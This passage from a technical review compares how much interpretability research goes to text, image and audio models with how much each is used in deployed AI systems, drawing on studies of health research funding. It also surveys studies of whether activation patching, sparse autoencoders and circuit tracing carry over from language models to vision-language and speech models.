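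| Robots run by learned models | Camera images, instructions | Yes | Missing | Injury or damage; harm rate missing | Physical safeguards; share reviewed missing |
| Police face recognition | Images | No | Searches missing | Wrongful arrest; total missing | An officer, sometimes a witness |
| Medical transcription | Audio, then text | Usually not | Consultations missing | Wrong treatment; harm rate missing | A doctor, sometimes without the recording |
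| Credit and insurance models | Tables | Usually not | Decisions missing | Lost loan, home or care; harm rate missing | Varies; appeals in some cases |

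## Comparing research shares with deployment shares

Dividing a modality's share of research by its share of deployed use gives the effort-to-use ratio:

effort-to-use ratio = research share / use share

The ratio is a modality's share of research divided by its share of use. If images make up 20% of research and 40% of use, their ratio is 0.5, so they get half the research they would get if researchers spread their work in proportion to use. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a higher ratio means the modality gets more research than its use alone would suggest. When the use share is small, a small difference in it changes the ratio a lot. For example, a modality with 5% of research has a ratio of 2.5 if it makes up 2% of use and 5 if it makes up 1%.

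A ratio of 1 is the best split only under particular assumptions. Suppose text makes up 80% of use and images 20%, and research on one teaches nothing about the other. Let r be text's share of research. If every doubling of effort on a modality brings the same gain, the total gain, weighted by use, is

0.8 log r + 0.2 log(1 − r),

which is greatest when r is 80%. Both ratios are then 1. But if the gain grows with the square root of effort, the total is

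0.8√r + 0.2√(1 − r),

which is greatest when r is 94%. The best ratios are then about 1.2 for text and 0.3 for images. Nobody has measured which curve is closer to the truth for interpretability research, and any findings that carry over from text to images would change the answer again.

### The same comparison in health research

For decades, health researchers have compared research with need. Gross, Anderson and Powe (1999) compared 1996 funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 29 diseases with six measures of the burden each disease causes. Funding had no significant relationship with the number of new cases, existing cases or days in hospital. It correlated weakly with deaths (r = 0.40) and years of life lost (r = 0.42), and more strongly with disability-adjusted life-years, or DALYs (r = 0.62). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.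 A correlation of 0.62 means DALYs account for about 38% of the variation in funding.

Whether a disease's funding looked high or low sometimes depended on the measure. Bioprocess Online's *Funding Priorities Under Scrutiny* (1999) gives the example of depression, which causes few deaths, so its funding looked high compared with deaths but low compared with disability. AIDS, breast cancer, diabetes and dementia, however, looked generously funded on all three correlated measures that Gross and colleagues used.

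Patient advocates objected that research on one disease often helps people with another. Harold Varmus, then NIH's director, found the overall correlation reassuring but noted differences of up to tenfold in funding between diseases with similar burdens. According to Bioprocess Online, he attributed these differences to the limitations of DALYs, inconsistent coding of research money, and the fact that drug companies and other agencies also pay for research on some diseases. Similar objections apply to modalities. Work on text may help explain image models, vision-language papers are hard to label, and AI companies do research that paper counts miss.

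Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) calculated the equivalent of an effort-to-use ratio for diseases in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*. They matched 134 diseases with papers from 2010 to 2014 and divided each disease group's share of papers by its share of the disease burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years. Diseases with a greater burden in rich countries, such as colon cancer, had 34% of the papers and 13% of the total burden, a ratio of 2.6. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, had 4% of the papers and 14% of the burden, a ratio of about 0.3.

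They also warn against expecting a one-to-one relation. For example, treatments exist for some complications of pregnancy, but many women can't get them, and more biomedical research won't fix that. Their data also show that paper counts can be a very poor measure of research effort. Businesses pay for about 60% of health research and development, yet staff at the 23 large drug companies in the study co-wrote only about 12,000 of roughly 600,000 health papers a year, or 2%.

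Later studies of NIH funding used the same NIH spending categories but reached very different conclusions. Ballreich, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category*, found that DALYs explained 29% of the variation in 2019 funding across 46 diseases. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations*, found that none of five burden measures explained more than about 5% of the variation across 26 conditions in the same year. *New Evidence on the Allocation of NIH Funds across Diseases* reports that funding for 107 diseases in 2008 was strongly related to both deaths and hospitalisations.

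Differences in method probably explain part of the disagreement. Ballreich and colleagues compared logarithms, which reduces the influence of the largest diseases, while Carter and Gevorkian compared plain percentages. Carter and Gevorkian also left HIV/AIDS, one of the 27 diseases, out of their main analysis because its very high funding and low US burden pushed nearly every result below 2%. One kind of system, such as driverless cars, could similarly skew a comparison of modalities.

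Matching shares at one moment are also weak evidence that researchers respond to change. In the study by Ballreich and colleagues, a disease's 2008 funding explained 88% of the variation in its 2019 funding, and changes in burden had almost no correlation with changes in funding (0.08). *Global distribution of research efforts* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) linked 8.6 million papers to disease burden and found that the gap between the two distributions halved from 1999 to 2019. This was mainly because the burden shifted towards diseases that were already being studied, since the gap shrank almost as much when research was held at its 1999 shares. Allowing for delays of up to ten years didn't change this result. COVID-19 was the exception, with respiratory infections and tuberculosis rising from 3% of disease-specific papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years.

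Similarly, if companies switch their AI agents from page text to screenshots, the ratio for images will fall even if the research stays the same.

### AI safety papers and deployed risks

The closest comparison for AI is about topics, not modalities. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies and six US universities. They used a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for keywords linked to high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They counted a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four as half a paper for OpenAI.

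After this adjustment, 67 of 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 university papers (6%) covered the high-risk areas. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems.

The percentages are weaker evidence for this than they look. They are shares of all generative AI papers, and only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers they count were safety research. The medical keywords were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper that mentions only radiologists wouldn't count. The original search used terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", which would leave out a lot of work on driving and medical scans.

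The larger problem is that there is no share of use to compare with the share of research. Strauss and colleagues reasonably argue from lawsuits and the companies' own risk statements that these areas matter, but that doesn't show whether 4% is a tenth of what it should be or about right. Their stronger evidence is that they found no papers on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them, although families had already sued over both. They also explain that a proper comparison is hard because companies hold the logs of what deployed systems do, and outside researchers rarely see them. Those logs would also show how often an agent receives a screenshot.

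### Turning counts into shares

Without those logs, a comparison by modality has to combine the published counts with assumptions. The main calculation divides research and use between text and images only, because audio has too few papers for meaningful ranges. A vision-language paper counts as half text and half images, as does an agent that works from both text and screenshots.

For explainability research as a whole, the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues is consistent with 282 vision papers and 170 language papers. Its vision total includes an unknown number, v, of vision-language papers. Moving half of each to text makes the image share

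(282 − v/2) / 452.

This is 62% if v is 0 and 50% if v is 112, the higher of the values assumed earlier.

For mechanistic interpretability, the NEMI workshop had five posters on image-only models, six on vision-language models, 26 on language and 35 whose titles named no modality. Splitting the vision-language posters evenly gives images 8 posters and text 29, plus any of the 35 that are about text. The image share is 22% (8 of 37) if the 35 are excluded and 11% (8 of 72) if they are all about text. Adding the 54 papers and abstracts from BlackboxNLP, and assuming that all of them are about text, lowers the 11% to 6% (8 of 126).

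The use side is harder because developers can tick several modalities for one agent. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 27 of 29 deployed agents accepted text, but the researchers' discussion gives no percentage for images. Suppose that 12 of those 27 also accept images, which is an assumed number. There are at least three ways to turn this into a share:

- Count acceptances. There are 27 for text and 12 for images, so images get 12 of 39, or 31%.
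- Give each agent one unit and divide it equally between the modalities it accepts. The 12 agents contribute half a unit each to images, so images get 6 of 27, or 22%.
- Do the same for each step of the agent's work, counting images only when they arrive. If the 12 agents receive an image at one step in ten (also assumed), and all the agents take the same number of steps, images get 0.6 of 27, or 2%.

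The last method is closest to what "use" ought to mean, and it is the only one that needs data from logs.

For software agents as a group, the AI Agent Index gives a middle estimate of 12% images. Seven of its 30 products operate browsers or other graphical interfaces, and counting those as half image and the other 23 as text gives images 3.5 of 30. Anthropic's sample of tool calls suggests an upper limit of 25%. Half of those calls were outside software engineering, and the limit assumes that each of them came with a screenshot and counts as half image, while no software engineering call had one. The calculation below uses 2%, from the assumed example above, as the low end.

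Weighting by consequence requires a bigger assumption. Let c be the part of the total expected harm that comes from systems that decide from cameras or medical images, such as cars and scan readers. Treat laser and radar data as images, and let software agents account for the rest of the harm, with images at 12% of their use. Then the image share is

c + 0.12(1 − c).

This gives 56% if c is 50% and 82% if c is 80%. Both values of c are assumed.

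### Where the answer holds and where it flips

The table combines these ranges into ratios. The low end of each ratio is the lowest research share divided by the highest use share, and the high end is the highest research share divided by the lowest use share.

| Research | Deployed systems | Images in research | Images in use | Image ratio | Text ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All explainability | Software agents | 50–62% | 2–25% | 2.0–31 | 0.38–0.67 |
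| Mechanistic only | Software agents | 6–22% | 2–25% | 0.25–11 | 0.80–1.25 |
| All explainability | Weighted by consequence (assumed) | 50–62% | 56–82% | 0.61–1.1 | 0.85–2.8 |
| Mechanistic only | Weighted by consequence (assumed) | 6–22% | 56–82% | 0.08–0.39 | 1.8–5.3 |

Under every assumption in the first row, images' share of explainability research as a whole is at least twice their share of software agents' use. If software agents are the relevant comparison, the wider field neglects text, whereas people who work on vision interpretability tend to say it neglects images.

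The complaint seems much stronger for mechanistic research on high-stakes systems. The image share of use is at least c, the share of expected harm from camera and scan systems, and the highest estimate of the image share of mechanistic research is 22%. So if c is above 22%, mechanistic research underrepresents images, regardless of how much software agents use images. For explainability research as a whole, the threshold is between 43% and 57%.

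The value of c is probably above 22%, because driver assistance and medical imaging affect very large numbers of people and their errors can kill. Coding agents could also do a lot of harm in total, though. At the rates in the invented example used earlier to weigh decisions, 3.5 billion file edits do as much harm as one death. Coding agents around the world could plausibly make that many edits, and some of their errors are far worse than the wasted hours in that example.

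For mechanistic work and software agents, the ratio for text stays fairly close to 1 throughout, while the ratio for images could be anywhere from a quarter to 11. Even with the image use share fixed at 12%, the image ratio ranges from about 0.5 to 1.9. These data therefore can't show whether mechanistic researchers study images too little or too much relative to how much deployed software agents use them.

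The weighted rows leave out the tabular models behind many credit and insurance decisions, because the research counts give no numerator for them.

Two of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built voice agents. If half of each voice agent's use counts as audio, audio's use share is 5%. Speech had three of the 455 modality labels in the conference survey, or 0.7%, so the ratio of research share to use share is about 0.13. But if both agents use the chained design, audio's share of the decisions is zero and the ratio can't be calculated. Audio research for these agents may therefore have a severe shortfall or none at all.

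### How counting errors create a mismatch

The research figures come from conference papers from 2023 to early 2025, while most of the agent use data are from 2025 and 2026. The gap matters because the mix of papers was changing. At ICML 2023, 17 papers had vision applications and four had language ones, so images made up 81% of the two combined. At ICLR 2025 the counts were 71 and 56, or 56% images. The ratio of images' research share to their 12% use share therefore falls from about 7 to under 5, before any adjustment for vision-language papers. Part of the drop may be due to differences between the two conferences.

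The modalities agents use are changing too. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed generally began with text because it is easier to test and debug, and many put off other modalities until the text version was reliable, so images may take a growing share of agents' work after the survey. The health study by Yegros-Yegros and colleagues compared the disease burden in 2010 with papers from that year and the next four, which gives researchers time to react. The equivalent for agents would compare use in 2025 with papers from 2025 to 2029, most of which don't exist yet.

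Counting vision-language models differently in research and in use can by itself create a mismatch. With the half-and-half rule on both sides, and all the unlabelled NEMI posters counted as text, images make up 11% of mechanistic research and 12% of software agent use, a ratio of 0.95. If the six vision-language posters instead count as language research, because the models answer in text, while the seven screen-operating agents count as wholly visual, the research share falls to 7%, the use share rises to 23%, and the ratio drops to 0.30.

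Counting each vision-language paper once for each modality causes a less obvious error. If the conference survey includes 112 of them, 282 of its 452 papers concern images and 282 concern text, or 62% each. Dividing both shares by use shares of 50% gives ratios of 1.25, which would mean that researchers overstudy both modalities. The research shares add up to 125%, so they have to be rescaled to 100% before the division.

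Treating accepted modalities as used ones makes the largest difference. In the example with 12 agents that accept images, the image share of use was 31%, 22% or 2%, depending on the method. If images make up 11% of mechanistic research, the ratio of research share to use share is 0.36, 0.5 or 5. A reader would call for more work on images based on the first ratio, but less based on the last.

Even if all the definitions agreed, the samples would be too small to give a precise ratio. In the simplest comparison, 11 of 75 posters dealt with images and seven of 30 agents operated screens, so the ratio of the two shares is 0.63. If both samples were random, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.5. Neither was random, since people submit posters to workshops that suit them and the index's compilers picked prominent products.

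The conference survey's coverage also distorts the consequence-weighted rows. It includes three general machine learning meetings, but radiologists and car engineers also publish in their own journals and at their own conferences, so research on high-stakes images looks scarcer than it is. The survey also errs in the other direction, because it counts a paper on how a classifier tells two bird species apart the same as one on how a car detects a cyclist. Counting papers on driving and medical scans separately, wherever they appeared, would correct both errors and would probably change the weighted ratios more than any refinement of the arithmetic.

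## Testing whether methods and findings carry over from text to images

The shortage of image studies matters less if text studies also help explain what models do with images. At NEMI, the equivalent of 8 posters covered images and 64 covered text, counting every poster with an unclear title as text. If a quarter of what researchers learn from the text posters also applies to images, someone explaining a decision based on a picture can draw on the equivalent of 24 posters instead of 8. Nobody has measured that fraction, and it could be high for methods and low for findings.

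A method carries over if it gives reliable results on a model that takes images as input. A feature carries over if the same internal pattern represents a concept in both modalities, for example by activating on both the word "dog" and a photograph of a dog. A computation carries over if the model computes its answer from an image in the same way as from text.

A model could pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it might have a single feature for the number three that is active for both a written "3" and a picture of three apples, but count the apples with components it never uses to count words in a list. A researcher who had studied how the model counts words would recognise the feature for three but would not know how the model counted the apples.

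### Patching with a puppy and a goat

Activation patching is a good test of whether a method carries over, because it depends on a careful comparison between two inputs. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, applied it to two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B (about seven billion weights) and the older, smaller BLIP. One of their examples compares a puppy lying on grass with a goat lying on grass. With invented probabilities, the procedure goes like this:

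1. The researcher gives the model the puppy photograph, asks "Is this a puppy or a goat?" and saves the activations. The model gives "puppy" a probability of 90%.
2. The researcher asks the same question about the goat photograph. "Puppy" falls to 10%.
3. The researcher runs the goat photograph again but, at one layer, replaces the activation at the word "puppy" in the question with the saved one. "Puppy" rises to 50%.

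The fraction of the behaviour restored is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5.

The question is identical in all three runs, so the activation at the word "puppy" can differ between them only because the model has already moved information from the picture to that word. A result of 0.5 means this one activation is enough to restore half the effect of seeing the puppy. Golovanevsky and colleagues report the numerator (40 points in this example) and a similar measure based on the model's raw scores for the right and wrong answers.

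Choosing the second picture is the hard part, because a photograph has no separate words to swap. In earlier work on BLIP, researchers added random noise to the image's vectors until the model failed. That destroys information about the grass and the lighting along with the puppy, so a successful patch doesn't show which information mattered. It also gives the model vectors unlike those it normally receives, so its components may behave as they never would on a real picture. Blurring or masking the photograph can cause the same trouble. Zhang and Nanda (2024), whom Golovanevsky and colleagues cite, found that noise can produce illusory patching results.

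Golovanevsky and colleagues' method, NOTICE, uses pairs of ordinary photographs whose labels differ in one respect. The puppy and goat photographs come from a dataset that labels each picture with a subject, verb and object. Other pairs change the state of an object or the expression on a face. To corrupt the text instead, the researchers keep the picture and replace both answer options with wrong ones that have the same number of tokens.

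The photographs still differ in ways the labels don't cover, such as the background. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders handle such differences well. They also used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to edit single photographs, for example by moving a man from sand to a chair. Patching with the edited photographs gave very similar results, although image generators sometimes add mistakes, such as extra fingers.

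Noise made only the final MLP layer look important, while the photograph pairs made early and middle layers look important. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the pairs more reliable, partly because studies of text had already found the middle layers important. Because they used the text findings to help judge the image method, the agreement with text is weak evidence that findings carry over. The agreement between the real pairs and the edited photographs is better support for NOTICE.

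Patching therefore works on these models if the pictures are well matched, but it revealed different mechanisms in BLIP and LLaVA. Some of BLIP's attention heads (the units that move information between positions) picked out the object in question or suppressed other objects. The important heads in LLaVA did neither. BLIP attends to the image in a separate step, whereas LLaVA puts image and text tokens in one sequence. So a finding about one vision-language model may not hold for another, and a finding about a text model may be even less likely to carry over.

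Lin and colleagues similarly judged that most text methods work on multimodal models without complex changes, but that getting meaningful findings takes careful adaptation. In one of their examples, researchers had traced factual recall in language models to the middle MLP layers. When Basu and co-authors (2023) used the same approach on image generators, they found that visual concepts such as artistic style were spread across the layers of the network that produces the picture.

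Their survey also lists gaps. Methods for steering multimodal models mostly relied on further training, while researchers could steer language models without it. Few people had studied how a model's neurons change when it receives the same text with and without a picture, a question close to this section's.

### One concept as a picture and as a word

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence that features carry over. It describes a neuron in CLIP's image encoder that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the word "spider". OpenAI compared the neuron with the "Halle Berry neuron", a cell in the human brain that responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

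However, CLIP's neuron receives the word as an image. The result shows that an image model learned to connect written names with what they refer to. It doesn't show that typed text and a photograph activate the same neuron, and a researcher would need that evidence to reuse findings from a language model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They used only text to train sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. One feature activated most strongly on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and also activated on pictures of it. Features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure responded to relevant images too.

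The evidence for text is much stronger than the evidence for images. The researchers checked what each of these features meant by having another model rate roughly 1,000 pieces of text that activated it, but for images they only showed examples. They also picked these four features for their straightforward meanings, so the result doesn't show what share of the features, up to 34 million in the largest autoencoder, respond to images.

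*Line of Sight* (2025) followed up the Claude result in open models, but with autoencoders trained on text and images together, using 1.2 million captioned pictures. Training on both can reveal image features that training on text alone would miss, but it no longer tests whether text features carry over to images.

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured how alike the two versions of a concept are. They trained separate autoencoders for pictures and captions on CLIP and three similar models, which represent both in one space. Then, for each of 65 kinds of object that people had labelled in the photographs, they found the picture feature and the caption feature that best identified it. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the shared space, and the cosine distance between two directions is

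1 − cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they are at right angles. The mean distance was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees.

Some of this could be chance, since two autoencoders trained on the same data also differ. But the distances between picture and caption features were larger than those between features from two picture autoencoders or two caption autoencoders.

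If a picture contains a concept with strength z, a researcher who looks for it along the caption direction will measure

z cos θ ≈ 0.49z,

plus interference from whatever else is in the picture. That may be enough to detect a large bridge in the middle of a photograph, but the researcher could easily miss a faint one in the background. A feature can therefore respond to both the word and the picture without being the same in each.

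*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable account of six models of this kind. Ordinary autoencoders tend to assign a picture and its caption to separate entries, so Dhimoïla and colleagues added a small reward for using the same ones. They found a set of shared entries that accounted for all of the match between pictures and captions. On artificial data with truly shared features, their autoencoder scored 0.52 for recovering how the features were used, while the ordinary one scored 0.29. The separate entries may therefore result from the autoencoder rather than the model it is used to study.

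Lee and colleagues object that rewards of this type make the rebuilt activations less accurate, while Dhimoïla and colleagues report no such loss. The two findings may be more compatible than they look. If two directions are 61 degrees apart, a single direction halfway between them would still capture 86% of the strength of each, since the cosine of 30.5 degrees is 0.86. One shared entry could then represent most of a concept in both modalities, and separate entries could cover the rest.

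*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that a feature can merit the same name in both modalities but differ in direction or effects. The studies of CLIP-like models also leave out question answering, which matters for agents. These models only match pictures with captions, although many vision-language models use one as their first stage.

### Using a text autoencoder on a model that sees

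If features carry over, an autoencoder trained on a language model should still work after developers adapt that model to handle images. Friedman and co-authors tested this on PaliGemma2-3B, which Google built from the text model Gemma2-2B. According to their abstract in the INTERPLAY Workshop's *Accepted Papers*, autoencoders trained on Gemma reconstructed PaliGemma's activations poorly. Across 26 layers, 37% of the features were less active in PaliGemma than in Gemma.

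The poor reconstruction is the more important result, because an autoencoder that can't reconstruct an activation is missing something that the model represents. A feature can become less active and keep its meaning, and some features would become less active after any further training, with or without images.

Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, had more success with the 10-billion-weight PaliGemma 2, a larger model in the same family. They took ready-made autoencoders for Gemma and chose 12 features whose descriptions mentioned fairness, gender equity or something similar. They adjusted these features while the model matched pronouns to people in photographs. Accuracy on one set of questions rose from 58% to 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

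This shows that a text feature can change what the model does with a picture, but not that the feature kept its meaning. The researchers tried five ways of adjusting each feature, at strengths from −40 to 40, so the best result partly reflects the number of attempts. The best setting lowered one feature for the ordinary questions but raised it for a version with misleading wording, which is hard to explain if the feature stood for fairness.

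There is also a simpler explanation for the higher score. Before the adjustment, the model was far more accurate on men than on women (roughly 95% and 21%, assuming equal numbers of each), so almost anything that made it choose the answer it had been giving less often would have raised its score.

A third result comes from *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, which kept Gemma-2-2b's weights fixed and connected a vision encoder to it through a trained adapter. In the middle and late layers, where image information matches language best, the study could use Gemma's existing autoencoders to identify the text features that the adapter was using.

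*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) helps explain these mixed results. It took autoencoders trained on a language model and continued training them on the vision-language model built from it, using 50,000 image-question pairs. One version was trained only on activations at text tokens, another only on those at image tokens, and a third on both. The text version reconstructed activations most accurately, and its features changed less than those of the other two, especially in the early layers.

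So an autoencoder from a text model is a reasonable starting point for studying the words in a conversation about a picture, but a worse one for studying the picture itself. Researchers have responded by adapting these autoencoders. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* also continued training text autoencoders from LLaMA-3.1-8B to see which features changed as the model learned to handle images. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides the autoencoder into a part that only image tokens can activate, a part that only text tokens can, and a shared part.

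### Same question, different components

*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model runs the same computation for a task given as a picture and as equivalent text. In one of its five tasks, the model counts the bananas in a picture of several objects or in a list such as "car flower banana". The others cover arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and whether a scene is happy or sad. The models were Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, which have roughly 7 to 12 billion weights.

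For each task and modality, the researchers looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could largely perform the task alone. They scored components with a fast approximation to activation patching, kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all the others' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. A set qualified if it preserved over 80% of the full model's preference for the right answer.

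They measured the overlap between the picture circuit and the text circuit as the number of components in both, divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Large circuits overlap by accident, so they corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes:

corrected overlap = (overlap − random) / (1 − random).

If two circuits have 100 components each and share 30, they overlap in 30 of 170 distinct components, or 18%. If random circuits overlap by 6%, the corrected figure is about 12%. This measure gives lower numbers than readers may expect, since each circuit shares 30% of its components with the other.

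Nikankin and colleagues found that the picture and text circuits overlapped by 18% on average, but the overlap varied a lot between parts of the prompt. They also swapped each part of the picture circuit with its counterpart in the text circuit and measured how well the resulting circuit did the task.

| Part of the prompt | Average overlap | Effect of swapping components |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or equivalent text | Near zero | Performance falls to that of random components |
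| The question | 12% | Little effect |
| The final position, where the model answers | 38% | Little effect |

The results of swapping components between modalities matter more than how many components the modalities share. The model uses largely different components for text and images when it reads the question and produces the answer, but those components do interchangeable work. A text study could therefore describe that work correctly and still name the wrong components for images. For the picture itself, neither the components nor their function carried over. That swap was cruder, though, because no single patch of a picture corresponds to a particular word, so the researchers had to treat each component as active across the whole picture or text.

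The models were usually less accurate on pictures than on text. The circuits suggested that this was because activations at the image tokens came to resemble those for the equivalent text gradually, and mostly in later layers, after the model had already passed information from the picture to the question and answer positions.

To test this explanation, the researchers ran each picture through the model, saved the image tokens' activations from a late layer, and ran the picture again with those activations inserted at an early layer. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap between pictures and text.

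The gains varied widely. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on the sentiment task, while the other 14 combinations of model and task averaged about 3.7. Gains on factual recall ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points. Some of the benefit could come from the extra processing, since the image tokens go through some layers twice. As a check, the researchers did the same with text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. Late alignment therefore seems to be a cause of the gap, but probably not the main one.

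The tasks were also simple. Every answer was a single word, and the researchers discarded prompts that didn't fit a fixed template. Reading a chart or comparing two scans might involve more of the kind of processing that didn't carry over.

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much greater overlap. The researchers searched the text model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B for neurons whose removal noticeably changed the model's output on reasoning problems. Of the 6,312 neurons that qualified in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) qualified in both. Disabling the shared neurons in three vision-language models lowered accuracy on a visual mathematics test to zero. Disabling the same number of random neurons lowered it much less.

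This doesn't contradict Nikankin and colleagues' findings, because the two studies made different comparisons. Cui and colleagues compared two models that share a language backbone, so much of the overlap may come from their common origin. Each problem also included the model's own written reasoning, even when it had a picture, so both models were processing a lot of text.

The experiment with disabled neurons is less convincing than it sounds. The test includes multiple-choice questions, so a score of zero is worse than guessing and suggests that the models had stopped giving usable answers. The researchers had selected the neurons for their large effect on the output, so random neurons are a weak comparison. It would have been fairer to compare them with equally influential neurons that the models don't share.

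Cui and colleagues have more practical evidence. They copied part of the difference in weights from the text model into the vision-language model, only at the shared neurons, and its mathematical performance improved. Learning to reason in text can evidently help a model reason about pictures. This supports the finding that the later stages of processing carry over better than the handling of the picture.

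### Tracing circuits through pictures

In 2025, Lin and colleagues described extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as an open problem. Nikankin and colleagues partly solved it within months. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (2026), Yang, Xiong and colleagues then adapted a more detailed method from language models to Gemma-3-4B, which has about four billion weights.

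The method replaces each MLP in the model with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Researchers can then trace how a feature in one layer raises or lowers features in later ones. Yang and colleagues extended existing tools for text models, including TransformerLens, to do this.

In one experiment, the researchers showed the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those they had found with a picture of Earth, the output changed to match Earth. This is good evidence that the features affect the answer. They also found that features combining what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20 of 34.

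When a picture showed a sum such as 1 + 2, features for the image of a "3" became active in the intermediate layers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model does part of the arithmetic visually. If so, studies of typed sums could not find this computation. But they acknowledge that they can't easily tell features that do the calculation from features that represent its result, so the model might calculate in some other way and then represent the "3" visually.

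The method carried over to images, but it required a lot of computation and manual work. Training the transcoders took about 60 hours on eight H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. For each picture and prompt, tracing the connections took 20 minutes on one chip, and interpreting about 1,000 features took another 20 hours. Images produced many near-duplicate features, which experts had to group by hand. Yang and colleagues studied one model and judged most results by inspection, so the method isn't yet a routine way to explain a model's decisions.

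*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used similar tools on captions and found that nouns and adjectives describing visible things depend on a small number of image regions. Connecting a word to a place in the picture would help someone check why a model mentioned a tumour or a pedestrian.

Several of these studies found that models combine image and text information late. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that, before the intermediate layers, image tokens draw mainly on other image tokens and text tokens on other text tokens. A closely related study, *Process-then-Retrieve*, examined PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL and found significant alignment between image and text only in the final layers. The exact layer depends on the model and the measure. Part of the pattern may also result from model design, since image tokens can't use the question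 at all in models where the image comes first and each position can draw only on earlier ones.

The late layers are therefore the best place for a researcher with tools built for text to start, although an explanation that starts there may miss an error in how the model first processed the image. In the Gemma-3-4B study, when the model was shown a hand with six fingers, its general concept of a hand strengthened features for "five", which outweighed the visual evidence for six. A researcher who examined only the answer would find strong support for "five" but would not see what had happened to the evidence for the sixth finger.

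The question-answering models whose internals researchers analysed or adjusted in these studies have about 12 billion weights or fewer, except Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic didn't disclose. The models behind leading commercial agents are probably much larger, and they may connect pictures and text differently. Training a model on both modalities from the start doesn't seem to be enough to make it use the same circuits for both. Nikankin and colleagues found largely separate circuits in Gemma-3, whose language component was trained that way, and in Qwen2-VL, whose language component began as a text model. Running their five tasks on small and large models from one family would show whether size makes a difference.

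## Interpreting speech and audio models

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that under 1% of the explainability papers they counted covered speech or audio applications. This gap would matter less if voice systems turned speech into text before making any decisions, because research on text models would then cover those decisions.

### A sarcastic "great" in two designs

Suppose an airline's voice agent tells a caller that a refund will take six weeks, and the caller says "great" in a sarcastic tone. In a chained system, a speech recogniser writes "Great." and passes it to a text model. The transcript is correct but omits the sarcasm, so the text model may close the complaint and have a speech synthesiser read out a cheerful goodbye. Because the tone never reached the text model, a researcher can't fully explain the mistake without also examining the recogniser.

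In a single model that takes in and produces sound, the encoder's vectors can carry pitch and timing. If such a model answers a caller's sarcastic remark cheerfully, the encoder may have lost the tone, the language model may have represented the remark as sincere, or the language model may have represented the sarcasm correctly and still produced the cheerful answer. The caller hears the same reply in all three cases, so a study has to trace the tone from the encoder to the answer to find the cause. It also has to explain the tone of the spoken reply.

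In OpenAI's GPT-Live arrangement, the sarcasm reaches a text backend only if the voice model puts it into words.

### Where speech models represent sounds and words

Interpretability research on audio models still relies heavily on observing activations without changing them, according to *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* (Chen, Huang and Lee, 2026). Much of this research studies speech encoders layer by layer. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) studied wav2vec 2.0, which learns from unlabelled recordings by picking out the true content of a hidden stretch from among distractors. They measured how closely each layer's activations matched known properties of the speech. The early layers matched basic acoustic features, and deeper ones matched speech sounds, then word identity, then word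 meaning. In the layers after those, the activations became more like the input again.

The researchers used the map to change how they fine-tuned the model for speech recognition, which reduced errors when labelled data was scarce. However, they didn't intervene on the activations, and the improvement doesn't show which information the original model relied on.

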